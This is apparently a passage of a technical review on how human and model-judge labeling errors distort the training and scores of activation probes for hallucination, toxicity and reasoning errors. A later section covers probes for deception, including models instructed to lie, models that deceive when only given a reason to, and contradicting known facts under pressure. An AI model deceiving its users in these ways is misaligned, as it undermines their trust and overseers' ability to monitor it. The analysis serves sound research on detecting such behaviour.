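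Two audits from 2026 use new human labels. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) had ten small models answer 200 questions about recurring events, 150 times each, and labeled the answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then studied numerical encodings of the finished answers, not the models' activations. Two doctoral students annotated 1,000 answers, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. Claude's labels matched the final human labels 87.9% of the time. On the 200 answers that both students labeled, they agreed 94% of the time, so ambiguous cases probably don't account for all of Claude's mismatches.

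The sample of 1,000 answers gives a margin of about two percentage points. That precision depends on the size of the sample, so it matters little that the sample is only about 0.4% of the dataset. But the sample averages only about five answers per question, and the overall rate, as with Jia and Mu's judge, doesn't show whether the errors are random or patterned. Claude might have been mistaken about 24 of the 200 events and mislabeled every answer to those questions. That would be much worse for this study than scattered errors, because the study compares correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and the two groups would be swapped for those 24 questions.

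*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) labels something narrower, whether a document that a model cites supports the sentence that cites it. The paper uses Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and compares 100 of its judgments with those of two human assessors, using kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. For example, if two raters each call 80% of citations correct, they will agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. The judge's average kappa with the human labels was 0.68, and the two assessors' kappa with each other was 0.71.

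The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, at least on average. But hallucinated citations are a minority. The judge labeled 200 of the 873 citations in the full dataset as hallucinated, so a sample of 100 with 50 from each model would contain only about 25. An error rate estimated from 25 cases can easily be off by 15 percentage points. Dassen and colleagues also report that the judge's labels varied by less than 1.5% when they changed its sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. That test measures repeatability and would not detect a mistake the judge makes every time.

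### What the search-based labels did for probes

Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes on their labels and tested them on held-out LongFact answers labeled in the same way. The probes reached an AUC of 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B. The best baseline that used only the model's output probabilities or repeated samples reached 0.76 and 0.71, respectively. When the researchers also trained small additions to the model's weights, the AUC rose to 0.89 and 0.90. They note that label errors limit how high such scores can go.

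An AUC of 0.87 still leaves many errors undetected. When the threshold was set so that the probe flagged 10% of the items labeled as supported, the linear probe for the larger model caught 65% of those labeled as hallucinated. The test covers only items that the labeler marked, so a probe gets no credit for flagging a fabricated name that the labeler missed. The labeler's missed errors therefore hardly affect the reported score, while its false alarms affect it directly.

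On TriviaQA, the linear probes reached AUCs of 0.92 and 0.95. A judge with reference answers labeled the model's answers. The researchers had the model answer each question five times and kept only questions where all five answers were right or all five were wrong. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the questions the model gets right only some of the time. The higher AUC could come from the cleaner labels, the easier cases or both.

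The researchers also relabeled 224 test answers with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923 for the smaller model and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the larger one. They take this as a sign that the labels are robust. It shows that the score doesn't depend much on which of the two Claude models did the labeling. But both models searched the same web, so comparing their labels would not reveal either the copied museum date or the founder missing from the web.

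Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by another, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly pick up signs of factuality that different models share. Errors in the labels could also explain this result. If obscure names and very precise figures are more likely to be labeled "hallucinated", a probe could learn to detect those features, which any model can recognize in any text.

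The results on mathematics problems are harder to explain that way. The probes were trained without mathematics labels, yet they separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.86 for the larger. A judge labeled each solution by whether its final answer was right, which does not depend on web coverage. The probes must have learned something related to correctness, or at least to the model's uncertainty, beyond the habits of a search-based labeler.

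### Four meanings of "true"

A labeler could follow its own procedure without mistakes and still label a different concept from the one the researcher has in mind. The museum, for example, opened in 1932, and the town archive's website has the correct date. The misprinted date, 1931, appears on several other websites, and suppose it also appears in a trivia dataset. The model under study confuses the museum with another one and answers "1923" however the question is phrased.

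| Concept | "1932" | "1931" | "1923" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | no | no |
| Correct by the reference | no | yes | no |
| Supported by a search | yes | yes | no |
| Believed by the model | no | no | yes |

"Believed" here means that the model gives an answer consistently and relies on it elsewhere in its output. The term implies nothing about consciousness. When webpages give incompatible dates, a search can support either one, and the label depends on which page the labeler finds and trusts.

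Support from a particular document is a narrower criterion still. In an example from Dassen and colleagues, a model states a correct fact but cites the wrong one of its sources, which contains conflicting information. Their labeler counts this as a hallucination, which suits their purpose because a reader who follows the citation can't verify the claim. But a probe for false statements should not flag that sentence.

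These concepts overlap a good deal in practice. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on answers labeled by whether they were faithful to a supplied text, then tested it on questions that other models answered from memory. Its average AUC was 0.69 for faithfulness to the text and 0.68 for the answers from memory. The detector reads the model's attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) instead of its activations, but the result suggests that unsupported and false statements leave similar traces in the model. Both scores are modest, so the two concepts could still differ considerably.

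Belief is the hardest of the four to label, because a single answer isn't enough to establish it. A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates, so the model in the example might occasionally write "1932" by luck. Ricco and colleagues studied only questions that a model had answered correctly several times, and they treat its wrong answers to those questions as failures to retrieve stored information. This is less convincing when a question has few plausible answers, since a model that picked at random among ten years would be right about 15 times in 150 attempts. Semantic-entropy labels get closer to belief by measuring how much repeated answers vary in meaning, although a model that always answers "1923" would look certain and still be wrong.

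The concept a researcher needs depends on the use. A tool that warns readers about errors should flag "1923" because the date is false, but a lie detector should not, because the model consistently treats that date as true. The lie detector should flag "1931" if the model wrote it only to agree with a user who had suggested it, even though the trivia dataset would mark that answer correct.

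## How do labeling errors change a probe's score, and can the score be corrected?

Wrong labels in the training set can give a probe the wrong direction, and wrong labels in the test set can give a misleading score to a probe whose direction is right. Many studies use the same labeler for both sets, so their published scores reflect both effects. Random errors are the easiest to analyze, because their probability depends only on the true class.

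### Random errors in the test labels

Let α be the share of labeled positives that are really negative, and β the share of labeled negatives that are really positive. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.2, and the probe would have an AUC of 0.9 if every label were correct. The observed AUC compares labeled positives with labeled negatives, and these pairs fall into four kinds because either label can be right or wrong.

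| Labeled positive is really | Labeled negative is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the labeled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 |
| negative | positive | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.1 |
| positive | positive | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.5 |
| negative | negative | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives 0.648 + 0.002 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.78. If A is the true AUC, the four products are (1 − α)(1 − β)A, αβ(1 − A), (1 − α)β/2 and α(1 − β)/2. The terms that contain A add up to (1 − α − β)A, and the rest add up to (α + β)/2. So:

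observed AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2

The 0.5 in the last two rows depends on the errors being random, meaning that a true sentence with the wrong label is no easier or harder for the probe than any other true sentence.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved this formula for any method of scoring examples. The formula implies that random errors pull every AUC toward 0.5 but leave the ranking of probes unchanged. In the example, a second probe with a true AUC of 0.86 would score 0.752, still behind the first, but the gap would shrink from 0.04 to 0.028. The paper also proved a matching formula for the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two classes, and gave evidence that few other measures have this property.

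A labeler's α and β depend on how common positives are, even if the rates at which it mislabels positives and negatives stay the same. Suppose the annotator who hits the wrong key for one true sentence in ten and one false sentence in fifty labels 1,000 true and 1,000 false sentences. Of the 920 sentences labeled "true", 20 are false, so α is 0.02. Of the 1,080 labeled "false", 100 are true, so β is 0.09. If there are instead 100 true and 1,900 false sentences, the same annotator labels 90 true and 38 false sentences "true", and α rises to 0.30.

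Setting the true AUC to 1 gives the label ceiling, 1 − (α + β)/2. For the annotator, the ceiling is 0.94 with equal classes and 0.85 with 100 true sentences in 2,000. The formula also gives the 0.875 ceiling for the labeler that marked every sentence containing "not" as false, since one of the four sentences it labeled false was true.

The formula for the ceiling worked even though that labeler's errors were patterned. A flawless detector that outputs only 1 or 0 gives every sentence in a class the same score, so it doesn't matter which of them have the wrong label. But the claim that no other detector can do better does depend on the errors being random. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, derive the best AUC that any detector could reach after a random share of the labels is replaced with coin flips. In the simplest case, where the replacements are positive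 as often as the original labels were, replacing 20% of the labels lowers a best possible AUC of 0.95 to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1, or 0.86. So no probe can be expected to score above the ceiling when the errors are random, but one can when they are patterned, as the probe that shared the labeler's mistake about "not" did.

Ushio and colleagues can also estimate the best possible AUC without knowing which labels are wrong, using the probability that each item would get a positive label. Suppose each text in half of a dataset would be called toxic by 90% of annotators, and each text in the other half by 10%. The best possible AUC against one annotator's labels is then 0.9. This method would be useful for toxicity, but repeated answers from one judge model could not replace labels from different annotators, because repetition doesn't reveal mistakes the model makes every time.

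Random errors also limit r² when the label is a number. Suppose a judge grades outputs from 0 to 100. Without error, the grades would have a standard deviation of 20, but the judge adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. The error contributes 100 to a total variance of 500, so even a perfect probe would reach an r² of only 0.8. The Stockfish terms have no random error because the program always gives a position the same value, so any difference between a term and the target concept is systematic.

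### Random errors in the training labels

The simplest probe, the difference between the class averages, withstands random errors well because, in expectation, they shrink the difference without changing its direction. In the city example, the true sentences averaged (2.5, 2) and the false ones (0.5, 1), a difference of (2, 1). With α at 0.1 and β at 0.2, the expected average of the labeled positives is 0.9 × (2.5, 2) + 0.1 × (0.5, 1) = (2.3, 1.9), and that of the labeled negatives is 0.2 × (2.5, 2) + 0.8 × (0.5, 1) = (0.9, 1.2). The difference between them is (1.4, 0.7), which is 0.7 times the original.

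Random labeling errors shorten a difference-of-means probe's vector without changing its direction. Suppose a fraction α of the labeled positives are really negatives, and a fraction β of the labeled negatives are really positives. The labeled positives' average is then (1 − α) times the true positives' average plus α times the true negatives' average, and the labeled negatives' average is (1 − β) times the true negatives' average plus β times the true positives' average. Subtracting the second from the first gives the true difference multiplied by 1 − α − β. Because the direction is unchanged, the probe ranks new sentences in the same order and has the same AUC on correct labels. However, steering with the shorter vector at the same multiplier changes the model's activations less.

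Label errors shrink the difference between the averages but leave the chance variation in them about as large, so the researcher needs more examples to find the direction equally well. A factor of 0.7 requires about twice as many (1/0.7²). With equal classes and 40% of labels flipped in each, the factor is 0.2, which requires about 25 times as many. Menon and colleagues prove that the guarantee on a learned scorer's performance weakens in proportion to 1/(1 − α − β). The same factor appears in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019), which deals with corrupted labels from keyword searches.

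Logistic regression has no such simple protection. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) traces the difference to the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize. Let z measure how strongly a probe's output agrees with the label, with negative values for disagreement. If the penalties for z and −z always add to the same constant, wrong labels add only a constant to the total, and the best probe stays the same. The penalty 1 − z has this property, since (1 − z) + (1 + z) is always 2. For a linear probe of fixed length with equally weighted classes, minimizing this penalty gives exactly the difference between the averages.

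The logistic penalty does not have the constant-sum property, because the penalties for the two possible labels add up to about 1.39 when z = 0 and about 3.10 when z = 3. Wrong labels therefore increase the penalty on confident scores and can change which probe is best. In Charoenphakdee and colleagues' experiments, losses with the constant-sum property did significantly better than many common alternatives on corrupted labels.

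Logistic regression can still work despite labeling errors. Menon and colleagues show that the more likely an example is to be really positive, the more likely it is to be labeled positive. A sufficiently flexible model that learns the probability of a positive label will therefore rank examples correctly by their probability of being really positive. The risk of failure is greater for a linear probe, which may be unable to represent either probability exactly.

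Unequal errors also shift the best cut-off. Suppose a labeler misses 30% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A text with an even chance of being toxic then has a 40% chance of being labeled "toxic" (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1). If a probe reproduces the labeler's probabilities, flagging texts that score 0.4 or higher gives the fewest real errors. The AUC doesn't show this shift because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

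Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, flipped training labels to test which probes could tolerate the errors. They used 113 yes-or-no datasets, for tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences, and probed layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels in steps of five percentage points and left the test labels unchanged, so the flipped labels could affect scores only through training.

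Kantamneni and colleagues compared ordinary logistic regression with a probe built on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one text. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept. The probe could use 128 of about 16,000 features. The researchers had hoped these features would help when labels are unreliable, but the autoencoder probe gave no meaningful improvement at any flip rate. Logistic regression did better on average, and the result was the same on Llama-3.1-8B.

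Flipped labels need not ruin the choice of features, partly because the researchers picked the 128 whose averages differed most between the two classes. Random flips shrink all the expected differences by the same factor, so their order stays the same until the flip rate reaches 50%, where every expected difference is zero. With at most about a thousand training examples, however, chance can reorder the features well before that point.

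Kantamneni and colleagues also decided not to use validation data with flipped labels to choose between probes, because those data no longer represent the test set. By Menon's formula, random flips would still leave the probe with the higher true AUC ahead on average, but by less. With equal classes and 40% flips, an AUC lead of 0.05 shrinks to 0.01. Their caution is reasonable because they normally validated on a fifth of the training data, or about 200 examples, where chance could easily hide a gap that small.

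*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a related case in which researchers trained the language model itself on sentiment labels, some of them flipped. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then quickly as more labels were flipped. GPT-2's accuracy was 91.3% with clean labels, 90.7% with 20% flipped and 75.5% with 40% flipped. For Qwen2-0.5B, the figures were 94.4%, 90.7% and 57.7%. Llama-2-7B kept 85.1% at the highest rate. It also did better with 30% flipped (95.1%) than with none (94.1%), so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

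If 20% of the test reviews' labels had also been flipped, GPT-2's measured accuracy would have been about 74% instead of 90.7%, even though the model would be just as good at recognizing sentiment. A low score against a poor labeler is therefore weak evidence that the probe learned little. According to the fine-tuning study, Zhu and colleagues found that BERT, an earlier language model, was robust to artificial label errors but much less robust to realistic ones that depended on the text.

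### Scores above the ceiling

Obeso and colleagues don't calculate how much errors in their search-based labels limit their probes' scores, but the limit can be calculated from their audit and the formula above. In that audit, the labeler caught 80.6% of planted errors and flagged 15.8% of unchanged items. Suppose first that these rates also hold for natural text, and that the labeler marks every error it misses as "supported".

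If half of the items are hallucinated, the labeler flags 40.3 hallucinated and 7.9 real items out of 100, so α is 7.9/48.2, or 0.16. The other 51.8 items include 9.7 hallucinated items that it missed, so β is 0.19. The ceiling is 1 − 0.35/2, or 0.82. No share of hallucinated items raises the ceiling above about 0.825, its value at 48%. Yet the linear probes exceeded it, with scores of 0.85 and 0.87, as did the stronger probes, which also adjust the model's weights, with 0.89 and 0.90. On HealthBench, a set of medical prompts held out from training, the four scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.91.

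When α + β is 0.35 and the observed AUC is 0.867, solving the formula for the true AUC gives about 1.06. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the formula's assumptions fit this case badly.

The labeler never marked the planted errors it missed, so the test leaves them out instead of counting them as "supported". The calculation above is therefore too harsh, and a fairer one for the test score sets β to zero and keeps only the false alarms. The missed errors do enter the training data, where every token outside a marked item counts as not hallucinated, though usually with a tenth of the weight of a token inside one.

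| Share of items really hallucinated | Ceiling if misses count as "supported" | Ceiling if misses drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.98 |

In the last column, whether the larger model's probes exceed the ceiling depends on how many of the labeled items are really hallucinated. The linear probe exceeds it only if fewer than about 30% are, and the stronger probe only if fewer than about 40% are. At those rates, the labeler would flag about 41% and 50% of the items, so counting the flags in the published dataset would show whether each score is above the ceiling.

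If the scores are above the ceiling, there are two likely explanations. The audit may overstate how often the labeler raises false alarms on natural text, perhaps because the rephrased Wikipedia passages were unusual. Or the labeler's errors may follow a pattern, and the probe predicts some of them, perhaps by giving high scores to real but obscure names.

The human check gives the first explanation little support. One person disagreed with the labeler on 16% of 50 items from natural text, which is no lower than the audit would suggest. But the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as low as 8%, and the person could also have been wrong. Deciding between the explanations requires more human labels, and in particular a record of whether the probe matches the labeler or the person when the two disagree.

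### Correcting the score with human labels

A researcher who knows α and β could correct an AUC by solving the formula for the true AUC, as with the hallucination probes. In the first example, an observed 0.78 would become 0.9. This works only if the errors are random. If they are patterned, the formula can give an impossible value or a plausible but wrong one. The plausible value is more dangerous because the mistake is harder to notice.

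*Prediction-powered inference* can correct a probe's score without any assumption about the labeler's errors. It takes the score from a large set of machine-made labels and subtracts the bias estimated from a small random sample that people have also labeled.

Suppose a probe's yes-or-no output agrees with a judge model's label on 86% of 10,000 items. People then label 400 more items drawn at random from the same source. On these, the probe agrees with the judge 87% of the time and with the people 80% of the time. The judge's labels therefore inflate the score by an estimated 7 percentage points, which corrects the probe's accuracy from 86% to 79%.

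We can also get the same number from the 80% agreement with people. The probe agreed with the judge 1 percentage point more often on the 400 items than on the 10,000, which suggests that the sample was a little too easy. Subtracting that point from 80% gives 79% again.

If the judge and the people gave different labels to 12% of the 400 items, the counts must be as follows.

| | Probe agrees with people | Probe disagrees with people |
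|---|---|---|
| Probe agrees with judge | 310 | 38 |
| Probe disagrees with judge | 10 | 42 |

The judge's labels and the people's labels differ on 48 items, and the probe matches the judge on 38 of them. If the judge's errors were random, a probe with 80% accuracy should match the people on about 38 of the 48. This probe matches them on only 10, so it has clearly learned the judge's mistakes.

The random-error formula would raise the score by 11 points here, when it should go down by 7. If the judge mislabeled 12% of each class at random, an agreement of 0.86 would imply a true accuracy of (0.86 − 0.12)/0.76, or 0.97.

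The uncertainty can be calculated from the difference, on each of the 400 items, between the probe's agreement with the judge and its agreement with people (each scored 1 or 0). This difference is 1 for 38 items, −1 for 10 and 0 for the other 352. Its average is 0.07 and its variance is 0.12 − 0.07², or 0.115, which gives a standard error of √(0.115/400), or 0.017. The sampling error of the 10,000 machine-labeled items adds almost nothing. The 400 human labels alone would give an accuracy of 0.80 with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 0.020.

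The improvement is modest. A researcher would need about 534 human labels to reach the same precision without the judge, so the 10,000 machine-made labels replace about 134 human ones. A more accurate judge would help much more. If the judge differed from people on only 4% of items and inflated the score by 2 points, the standard error would fall to about 0.011.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If its labels differed from people's on 20% of the items and still inflated the score by 7 points, the standard error would be 0.022, higher than with human labels alone. The usual remedy is to apply only part of the judge-based adjustment. In the original example, subtracting about two thirds of the 1-point difference between the samples from 0.80 works best, and lowers the standard error slightly, to about 0.016. If the judge is useless, the best fraction to apply is close to zero,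 so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

The same correction works approximately for AUC. The researcher calculates the AUC against the judge's labels on the large set, then adds the difference between the human-label AUC and the judge-label AUC on the checked sample. Because AUC compares pairs of items, the simple standard error above doesn't apply. Researchers usually estimate the standard error by drawing many new samples of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the corrected AUC each time.

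Rare concepts make this harder. If 5% of texts are toxic, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 toxic ones, too few to estimate AUC precisely. A researcher can oversample the texts that the judge flags, as long as they know the sampling rates. If people check one flagged text in five and one unflagged text in fifty, each flagged text they check counts as 5 texts and each unflagged one as 50. Unflagged texts still need a chance of selection, because otherwise people would never find the toxic texts that the judge missed.

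The random sample is the one condition that a researcher can't drop. Checking only the items where the probe and the judge disagree would take less work, but it would miss the items where both are wrong. In the example, people would check 52 items instead of 400 and side with the probe on 10 of them. The probe's score would rise from 87% to 89.5%, because the 38 items that both got wrong would still count as correct. An audit of another dataset, such as Fujikawa and Sato's audit of TruthfulQA, can't replace the random sample either.

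The sample must also be large enough. Comparing the probe's output with the person's labels on the 50 items in Obeso and colleagues' human check could give a rough correction. But with 16% disagreement, the standard error for an accuracy would be nearly 6 percentage points, which is too large to tell a good probe from a mediocre one.

Even a perfect correction only replaces the judge's labels with people's, so it matters who the people are and what definition they follow. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset labeled for grammatical acceptability, and took the majority vote as the correct label. By that standard, 25% of the dataset's labels were wrong. Warstadt and colleagues had earlier used native speakers for a similar check and found 13% disagreement. A researcher who used the models' vote in place of human labels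 would therefore estimate nearly twice as many errors and could correct a probe's score by the wrong amount.

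## What does a probe learn when the labeling errors follow a pattern?

When labeling errors follow a pattern, a difference-of-means probe also learns the feature that goes along with the mistakes, which changes the direction of its vector. Random errors shorten the vector without changing its direction.

### A labeler that flags every group mention

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts, half of them toxic. One in five of the toxic texts and one in five of the harmless texts mention a social group, such as a religion or a nationality. The labeler labels all the toxic texts as toxic, but it also labels every harmless text that mentions a group as toxic.

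| Texts | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with a group mention | 100 | toxic |
| Toxic, without one | 400 | toxic |
| Harmless, with a group mention | 100 | toxic |
| Harmless, without one | 400 | harmless |

Suppose also that one activation averages 1 for toxic texts and 0 for harmless ones, and that another is 1 if the text mentions a group and 0 otherwise. Of the 600 texts labeled "toxic", 500 are toxic and 200 mention a group, so the two activations average 0.83 and 0.33. Both average 0 over the 400 texts labeled "harmless". The difference between the averages is (0.83, 0.33), which gives group mentions 0.4 times the weight of toxicity. With correct labels, the difference would be (1, 0).

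If the labeler had instead called 100 randomly chosen harmless texts toxic, group mentions would be about equally common under both labels. The expected difference would then be (0.83, 0), which is shorter but points in the right direction.

Collecting more texts doesn't help, because a million texts would contain the same proportions and give the same 0.4, with less chance variation. Logistic regression would learn the pattern even more thoroughly, because every text with a group mention is labeled "toxic", so training keeps raising the weight on mentions until a penalty on large weights stops it.

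The table shows how this affects the AUC of three probes when the toxicity activation is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first AUC for each probe uses the true labels, and the second uses the labeler's.

| Probe | AUC against the truth | AUC against the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only toxicity | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Trained on the faulty labels | 0.91 | 0.90 |
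| Reads only group mentions | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The labeler's grades put the two best probes in the wrong order. Random errors would do this only by chance, because they shrink every probe's lead by the same factor. The faulty probe's true AUC is only 0.01 lower, but its extra errors are concentrated in one kind of comparison. When a toxic text that mentions no group is paired with a harmless text that does mention one, the faulty probe ranks them correctly 80% of the time, compared with 92% for the probe that reads only toxicity.

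The last row describes a network with no information about toxicity, yet its probe still scores 0.67 against the labeler. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports a similar experiment, in which the representation lacked the concept's feature but kept one for the network's main task. Probe accuracy was about 50% when the concept and the task were uncorrelated, and rose with the correlation.

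### The probe that reached 99.9%

The clearest real case of patterned labeling errors is the keyword rule that Jia and Mu used to label how a model continues after an error in its reasoning. They inserted the errors in seven ways. Two changed a number or an operator in a step of the model's solution to a school math problem. The other five made a step misleading, for example by declaring a wrong answer certain or ruling out the right one.

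The rule mistook correction words in the inserted text for corrections by the model. It also missed math solutions in which the model kept calculating with the right number and never mentioned the wrong one. When a judge model replaced the rule, the share of math continuations labeled as silently ignoring the error rose from 41% to 94.5%.

The probes read activations from just before, at and just after the inserted step, where they could easily detect the type of inserted text. Jia and Mu conclude that the probe with 99.9% accuracy was detecting this type instead of the model's behavior. Accuracy fell to 75.0% with the judge's labels, which were also less strongly associated with the insertion type (0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with more than 0.4 for the rule's labels).

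Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for everything. An association only a little above 0.4 would be too weak for the insertion type alone to predict 99.9% of the labels, so the probe may have used finer details, such as the keywords themselves. A three-class probe that accurate must also separate the continuations that followed the error from all others. Yet a separate probe for that distinction reached only 86.2%, and Jia and Mu report that changing the labels hardly affected it. These results are hard to reconcile if, as they say, the data were the same. The 25-point drop is still good evidence that the labels mattered, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

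The 75.0% should also be compared with a baseline of about 67%, the share of continuations used for the probe that had the label "silently ignored". Always guessing that label would have been right that often. On a sample with more even classes, the probes beat always guessing the most common label by 13 to 29 points.

The worse labels produced the higher score here. If accuracy means agreement with the labels, this contradicts Jia and Mu's claim that label quality sets an upper limit on probe accuracy. Poor labels limit what a researcher can learn about the model's behavior from a score.

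#### The judge's own pattern

The judge model introduced a different problem. It labeled anywhere from 4.0% to 89.2% of continuations as silent, depending on which of four prompts it was given, and much of that variation comes from an unsettled definition. In one example, the inserted step sets "not(True)" equal to True, and the model continues with the correct value, False, without comment. This counts as an implicit correction under the main prompt, but as silently ignoring the error under the "strict correction" prompt.

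The two people who checked 500 continuations counted a correction only if the text showed that the model had noticed the error. They agreed with each other on 97.4% of the continuations, so people could apply the definition consistently. The study's labels matched theirs on only 76.0% when all three classes were compared, but on 96.2% when the question was just whether the model followed the error. Of the 119 continuations that the study had labeled as open corrections, the two people labeled 86 as silent. Labels from the "strict correction" prompt matched people's labels 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the main prompt.

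The judge's mistakes also follow a pattern. It labeled 35.3% of continuations as open corrections when the inserted text contradicted a factual premise, a higher share than for any other type of insertion. People read all 31 of these supposed corrections in their sample as silent, compared with 55 of the other 88. A probe trained on the judge's labels could therefore still gain accuracy by recognizing the inserted text.

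Even the labels for the simpler question contained mistakes. Jia and Mu could not have found them with the four prompts, because they did not re-judge the continuations labeled as following the error. The human annotators found 18 mistakes among those continuations, all in BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. In 15 of the 18, the program that extracts the final answer had picked up a stray letter "A". In a random sample of 25 BBH continuations, people judged that 6 followed the error, while the study had labeled 11 that way.

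#### Why multiplying the accuracies fails

Jia and Mu also compared human labels with a probe that separates silent continuations from all others. The probe agreed with the judge 78.1% of the time on held-out data and with a person 66.7% of the time on 198 continuations from an earlier pilot. To explain the gap, they multiplied 0.781 by 0.738, the rate at which the judge agreed with the person, and got about 0.58.

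The product counts only the cases where the probe agrees with the judge and the judge agrees with the person. With two classes, the probe also agrees with the person when both disagree with the judge. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, this adds 0.219 × 0.262, or about 0.06, and raises the prediction to 0.63. The 95% interval for the observed rate, 0.598 to 0.729, includes 0.63 but not 0.58.

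Without independence, the same two accuracies allow agreement anywhere from 52%, if the probe repeated every one of the judge's mistakes, to 96%, if it departed from the judge only where the judge was wrong. The observed 66.7% gives no sign that this probe copied most of the judge's mistakes, but the comparison is rough because the two accuracies come from different sets of continuations. The probe is also not very good by human standards, since always answering "silent" would have scored 60.6%.

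Other judges make patterned mistakes too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judge models, none of them its maker's strongest, on small edits to scientific claims. Three people decided which edits made a claim go further than its evidence, and each judge's cut-off was set so that it rarely changed its verdict on harmless edits. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They detected 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". A probe trained on these judges' labels would get little training in treating a missing hedge as overclaiming.

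### Labels inherited from how a text was made

Some labels depend only on how a text was produced. For example, a researcher tells a model to lie, collects the output and labels it "deceptive". Chen and colleagues call such labels "provenance-inherited". The labels can all be correct and still make a poor test, because anything else the instruction changed, such as length or tone, also predicts them.

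Chen and colleagues measured how well these side effects predict the labels. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and short letter sequences to identify which of two texts a dataset labeled as better. The predictors were right for 99.6% of pairs in a dataset with inherited labels and for between 55% and 67% in four public datasets, where chance is 50%.

The highest of the public scores, 67.4%, was for MT-Bench, whose labels are people's votes. Chen and colleagues had expected such labels to be harder to guess, and they say that either their definition is incomplete or people's preferences are partly preferences about length. Controlling for a surface feature can also create the opposite bias. Another dataset, RewardBench, was designed to keep the better answers from being the longer ones, and now picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

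Researchers can run the same check on a probe study's labels by training a predictor that uses only surface features of the text. If that predictor does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the model represents the concept.

#### Instructions to deceive

Deception probes often use inherited labels. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a method in which the model receives the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to identify the preceding instruction from the activations. It can't rely on the statement's wording, which is identical in both cases. But the instruction also affects the activations for the later text, so the probe may detect traces of the instruction rather than an intention to deceive.

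In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes with different instructions, statements, layers and token selections. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of statements only 2.5%. They take this as evidence that the probes capture deceptive intent. It could also mean that the wording of the instructions defines the concept, much as the judge's prompt did for Jia and Mu.

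With the standard instructions, the probe had an AUC of 0.374 on a test of whether models contradict facts they know when under pressure to lie, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Instructions written specifically about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUC to 0.697. That gain is somewhat optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best instructions for each dataset using the results on that dataset. When they chose a single probe on separate data, the average AUC over ten datasets rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

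Probes trained on inherited labels can get a perfect score that doesn't carry over to another setting. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares two sets of responses from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the first, the model was instructed to deceive, and in the second, the scenario only gave it a reason to. The first set took its labels from the instructions, while a judge model labeled the second. Probes trained and tested on instructed deception had an AUC of 1.000. The best of them reached 0.918 on uninstructed deception, while probes trained on uninstructed deception reached 0.981.

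The loss was much larger when the probe also had to name the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples identified only 16.4% of uninstructed fabrications, compared with 92.5% for probes trained on uninstructed ones. On 120 hand-labeled responses, the judge's labels matched a person's 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission. In some disagreements, the judge reported an omission only because the response left out details the user didn't need.

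Luikham suggests that the noisier labels may have helped the probes trained on uninstructed deception by making them rely less on features of one setting. A simpler explanation is that the instruction made the instructed cases unusually easy to tell apart. The experiment changed the labels and the scenarios together, so it can't show which explanation is right.

#### Taking the giveaway text out

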